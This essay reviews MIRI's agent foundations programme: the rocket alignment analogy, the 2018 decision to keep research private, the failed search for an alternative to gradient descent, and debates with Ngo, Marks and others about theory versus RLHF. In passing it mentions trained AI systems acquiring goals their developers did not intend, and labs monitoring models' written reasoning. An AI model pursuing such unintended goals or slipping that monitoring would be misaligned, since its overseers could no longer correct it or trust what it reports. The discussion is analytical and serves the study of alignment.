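Alfonso plans to fit the rocket with steering fins and correct its course on the way. Beth replies that fins may stop working high up, so the rocket could make small corrections to a good course but couldn't turn round if the course was bad. A commenter on the forum LessWrong sided with Alfonso. He or she argued that engineers who reached orbit and found that heading straight for the Moon didn't work could call in mathematicians to fit a curve relating the Moon's position to the rocket's thrust. The curve might be good enough even without a theory of gravity. Another commenter, apparently Bensinger, doubted that basic research could work that quickly. The reason given in a further reply was that researchers often need one insight before they can begin on the next.

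The history of AI supports Alfonso here. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that alignment will go the same way. The history of rocketry supports both sides. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that Newton's mechanics was necessary for reaching the Moon but lists other problems, many of them at least as hard. Chemists had to find fuels that were powerful without being too explosive, and one early candidate tended to blow off fingers. Engineers needed materials that could survive temperatures from about −155 °C to 1,650 °C. In 1800 it would have been a mistake to stop theoretical work on orbits or to tell chemists to drop their experiments because they weren't working directly on the Moon.

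Yudkowsky's dialogue leaves out the possibility that one failure could kill everyone, which makes learning by experiment much less attractive. One reviewer thought the omission gave sceptics an easy answer, that if conditions are different in space, people will find out when they launch things into it. Defenders replied that an analogy need not match in every respect, and that MIRI had covered the danger elsewhere. Yudkowsky discussed the danger again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists problems he thought people were not on course to solve by the "first critical try".

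The dispute returned in April 2023, when SpaceX's Starship exploded on a test flight. Yudkowsky took the failure as a sign that people were not ready to build a superintelligence that has to work the first time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, examined why that message had failed to get across. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's case confused having no second chance with having no chance to experiment. A company can run many tests before a launch that must succeed. It can manage if getting that launch right adds 10% to the cost, but if the cost rises tenfold, the problem becomes political. The commenter guessed from Starship's failure that the extra cost was at least 1%, and perhaps 10%. For AI, much depends on whether experiments with weaker systems reveal how stronger ones will behave. MIRI's defenders doubted that they would, and if they are right,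 theory becomes much more important.

The dialogue is also persuasive partly because every reader knows that Beth is right. One reader who was new to MIRI's work came away less convinced of its value, because they expected AI researchers to be far more competent than the spaceplane engineers. They preferred Jessica Taylor's 2017 explanation. Others wrote that they now understood for the first time why MIRI studied decision theory. The commenter who was apparently Bensinger said that the dialogue described one way things might be, so that people could look for evidence about whether they were in that situation, and that none of it was an argument for Yudkowsky's view. That is a reasonable defence, but a sceptic who finishes the dialogue still has no new reason to think that AI researchers lack a basic theory, as the dialogue's engineers lack calculus.

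The analogy also fails when applied to an AI's goals. Someone who can predict a rocket's path knows much of what they need to hit a chosen point, and can change the thrust and direction. A theory of how an ideal agent reasons does not show what goals a particular AI has, or what its designers should adjust to change them.

### Whether outsiders can test deconfusion

Soares admitted that, for the moment, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. For digits further and further along in π, logical induction gives each possible value a probability that approaches 1/10, provided no fast method predicts the digits better than chance. Outsiders with the training can confirm this from the proofs, but they cannot confirm in the same way that logical induction brings aligned AI any closer. Beth similarly admits that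 her cannonball might teach her something fundamental "or maybe not".

Outsiders could check even less of the work on tiling agents. In the same update, Soares said he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem and a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". In its fundraising post that year, MIRI called several recent public results relatively small compared with this forthcoming paper and one other.

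A better test, given Soares's claim that deconfusion passes from person to person, is whether people who study MIRI's work begin to think more clearly about AI. Soares reported that he kept meeting deep misunderstandings among people who had read some of the papers. He partly blamed his own academic papers, which did a poor job of explaining what had puzzled him because no AI journal or conference seemed to want papers whose main result was that the authors were less confused. He added that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to tell a real advance from a truism.

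One remedy is to publish the puzzles before solving them. MIRI did this in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein included logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection in their agenda. When logical induction appeared two years later, outsiders could see that it addressed a question MIRI had already asked, though they could still disagree about whether the question mattered.

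## The 2018 decision to keep research private, and what followed

In the 22 November 2018 update that explained deconfusion, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular release to improve safety. Nate Soares knew this would disappoint people, because they normally expect a research nonprofit to do good by publishing.

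### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI kept its research private partly to work faster. It wanted concepts clear enough for rigorous safety engineering before anyone built AGI, and explaining its intuitions to outsiders took time away from that work. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, since half-formed ideas were not much use to them. He also thought that most work motivated by AGI safety already aimed at persuading people or drawing them into the field, so MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the problem.

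The other main reason was fear of speeding up AI. An insight about alignment might help someone build a more capable system five or ten years later, and judging whether it will takes a lot of thought. Many MIRI researchers, including Soares, found themselves avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for this risk. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group without a long approval process. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if MIRI considered publishing it.

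The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impression, and feeling freer does not show that their ideas were better. But a commenter under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the update, described a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack for fear of giving someone the idea.

### A replacement for gradient descent

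Soares described the new research only in outline. Its most ambitious aim was an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program measures the error in the network's outputs, works out how a small change in each weight would affect it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w with

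w − η∇L(w)

where L is the error, ∇L(w) is its slope and η sets the size of the step. Many repetitions can produce a very capable system without anyone choosing, or knowing, how it reaches its answers. Soares feared that such a system could end up with goals different from the one its developers trained it on. His precedent was evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who use birth control.

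MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but be transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not expect the method to match existing ones for speed or convenience. It also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to hand-written rules, and ran computer experiments on alignment problems it considered deeper than any people had tried that way before. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner about three years earlier. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical rigour.

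Software let MIRI test its intuitions, which partly answers the 2017 complaint that HRAD had no empirical feedback, but outsiders could not see the results. The research would also have been harder to adopt, because a lab convinced by it might have had to replace the method it used to train all its systems. Soares admitted that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in the work, and that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. One commenter under Bensinger's post doubted that a different kind of model would help much, because anything that can recognise a cat would be complicated. He thought one might at best divide the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to follow.

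### Results to spread and results to hold back

Soares used two analogies to explain when MIRI should publish. The first was interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, which introduces small errors into calculations. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number lies between 2 and 3, its square root lies between √2 and √3. Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up gives 1.41 and 1.74, and the true answer must lie between them. This takes more work than an ordinary calculation, and the only reason to do it is to be sure how large the error can be. If MIRI's results turned out like this, Soares thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage the people building capable AI to adopt them.

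The second was probability theory. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody can recognise a cat with probability theory alone and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. For example, programmers commonly train a classifier to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1, so a confident mistake is penalised far more heavily than a slight doubt. A theory of alignment might similarly open up new ways of making AI more capable, and Soares thought it much less clear that MIRI should publish in that case.

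These analogies suggest a problem for adoption. Labs have a commercial reason to use a result that makes AI more capable, which is the kind MIRI would hesitate to release. MIRI could safely publish a result that resembled interval arithmetic, but using it would take a lab extra work without making its AI more capable. Soares did not explain what would persuade a lab to do that work.

He did point out that the danger was smaller if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities research. In that case, most of their value would come from direct use on deep learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

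### Whether developers can adopt what they cannot see

Soares agreed that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI. He expected to wait until MIRI had distilled its understanding into something easy to pass on, as Maxwell did with Faraday's notes. MIRI might share it earlier with a single developer, if that developer asked, was committed to the common good, took security seriously and had a strong interest in deconfusion.

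This removes the contradiction only if MIRI finishes in time or the right developer appears. In 2017 MIRI had described the sort of project it thought could build AGI safely, one with tight security, trustworthy leadership and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. It did not believe any existing project met all its conditions. A developer would also have to become interested in research it could not read. Soares acknowledged that delay would give other people less time to build on the results and might lead them to waste effort discovering the results independently.

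He listed five further drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, do less to speed up other people's work, get less useful feedback, have more trouble raising money from donors who could not see what they were paying for, and face the social and practical burdens of secrecy. He hoped to offset part of the first and was not very worried about the second, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other three in full.

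MIRI could better afford to keep research private in 2018 than a few years before. MIRI (2018) told donors that it had spent $2.1 million in 2017, would spend about $3.5 million in 2018 and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. It also kept publishing some agent foundations work and kept hiring for it, though much more slowly than for the new research.

Ben Pace, commenting under Bensinger's post, called the policy very bad for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an organisation focused entirely on research. A researcher planning a dissertation on related problems worried about duplicating results MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs might still be students, who learn how to think about the subject by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

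The policy also removed the evidence that Dewey had hoped to get from other researchers' interest in MIRI's work. After 2018 they could not praise or use most of what MIRI found, so their silence about the new research was no longer evidence against it. But by keeping its findings private, MIRI also gave up its best means of persuading sceptics.

### How MIRI judged the research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI was looking for other plans. Because it had kept the details private, outsiders cannot tell whether the search for an alternative to gradient descent was misguided or just too slow, or whether anyone else could have used part of it.

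In 2021 a MIRI staff member explained that the biggest reason it had turned away from agent foundations was that it had come to expect AGI sooner. MIRI still thought that progress on the theory would be useful but doubted there was time to finish the core of it. The following year a staff member reported that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to concentrate on. The work had produced results, but too slowly for them to believe it would make the difference to human survival. Other MIRI researchers were still pursuing the older programmes.

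In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the subject far better. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and ChatGPT's release had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. In a poll the previous autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. One staff member disagreed, thinking research was still what MIRI did best, and suggested using agent foundations to help governments set safety standards. The theory would then have a use that did not depend on labs adopting it.

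MIRI said it changed its strategy because it had too little time, and it still thought that people understood far too little to align a very capable AI. The change therefore doesn't show that Dewey was right about the theory itself, although a theory that arrives after AGI would be no use to the people who build it.

### What the labs used instead

The labs, meanwhile, were developing methods that worked directly on language models. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, traces this history in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). The most important of these methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a system for outputs that people prefer. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers first used it to teach simple behaviours in toy environments and later applied it to language models. OpenAI found that its raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT,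 a model with 1.3 billion weights that was trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, and DeepMind and Anthropic also built assistants with it. Anthropic then replaced some of the human judgements with an AI's. By 2026, according to Ngo, it was using AI throughout its safety work and trying to automate alignment research. The method's inventors presented RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people, but Ngo thinks the next step mostly never came. The labs did adopt something close to the learning from people that Dewey favoured, and they had an obvious commercial reason to do so. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

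Ngo thinks safety researchers went wrong by choosing work for its direct usefulness. They had meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but they helped to create ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversation instead of using RLHF. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first and made it more abrupt later. Ngo finds Christiano's argument hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT result. One researcher told him that the result may exaggerate the benefit of RLHF, because the model had been trained to please the same sort of raters who then judged it.

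It is harder to establish whether any lab has used agent foundations. In the replies to Ngo, a commenter listed research that combines it with neural networks. In one experiment, Kimi, a Chinese language model, favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Other papers on the list test whether a model's probabilities or preferences are consistent with one another. This research is close to Dewey's idea of trying HRAD on AlphaGo. It shows that researchers can use the theory to study real systems, but not that a lab has trained a model differently because of the results.

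Published work also leaves out some of the research done at AI labs. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI, wrote in the same discussion that he published less than he used to because some of his work was too mundane to write up, some contained proprietary information, and some would have helped competitors.

### Ngo's case for theory, and the replies

Ngo thinks that MIRI and Christiano both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch. He agrees with Christiano that AGI is likely to be "prosaic", meaning that people could build it without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But he thinks a theory of intelligence could still help developers align a neural network they had built without one. Developers apply alignment techniques throughout training, so they would not need the theory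 before they started.

This is an easier form of adoption than the one MIRI had in mind in 2018, since no lab would have to give up gradient descent. But it conflicts with MIRI's view at the time that systems built on the principles of existing ones would be too opaque to align. Ngo says that agent foundations is going very well and names Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both known for their work at MIRI, among the people making important progress. He adds that other scientists can take decades to recognise a breakthrough. He may be right, but he does not describe a technique that a lab could try now.

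Ngo has also criticised Dewey for relying on the taste of AI researchers who did not yet take the risks of AGI seriously. That is a fair objection to using the field's general lack of interest as evidence. It applies less to the four advisors Dewey mostly relied on, because they worked on AI safety themselves.

Marks disagreed with Ngo about how science makes progress. He thought practical applications were a good way to find out which insights were real, and that people who judged theories by argument alone were likely to fall for intellectual fads. He accepted that alignment work had often made AI more profitable, but he wanted a more careful account of the work's benefits, since AI systems of that time mostly did not cause havoc and wrote out much of their reasoning in words that people could monitor. Ngo attributed most of this to luck. But he said he had moved somewhat towards thinking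 RLHF had been a reasonable bet after someone pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on it for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too far.

Other people doubted the theory itself. One suggested that intelligence was probably too complicated to be described by anything like the laws of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, though he allowed that some subjects had never yielded a simple theory. An early contributor to agent foundations, whose work underlies a well-known result on cooperation between programs, made a more damaging comment. He loved the field as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection between it and the AI that companies were building.

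MIRI had long worried that a successful theory would also make AI more capable. Ngo believes that agent foundations helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, but he conceded that he had not yet explained why. He gives MIRI credit for keeping its research private when publishing would have brought it more prestige. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, replied that in early 2023 his group saw several ways to get more out of language models and wrote none of them up. The group received almost no credit for this restraint and had trouble keeping staff and finding money. One commenter proposed that researchers post a hash of a secret idea, a short code that would not reveal the idea but would later prove they had written it down. Another replied that writing up an idea well enough to prove anything would take too much work.

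If the theorists succeeded, one sceptic asked Ngo, "why should labs listen to you?" The sceptic also asked whether the theorists would trust the labs enough to tell them. Another commenter answered that the people who run the labs want to survive like everyone else and would probably accept a satisfactory plan, especially if it let them keep their power, though perhaps only after many people had begun to promote it publicly. Before promoting a plan, people outside the labs would need to read it and judge it for themselves, which they could not do with research that MIRI kept private.
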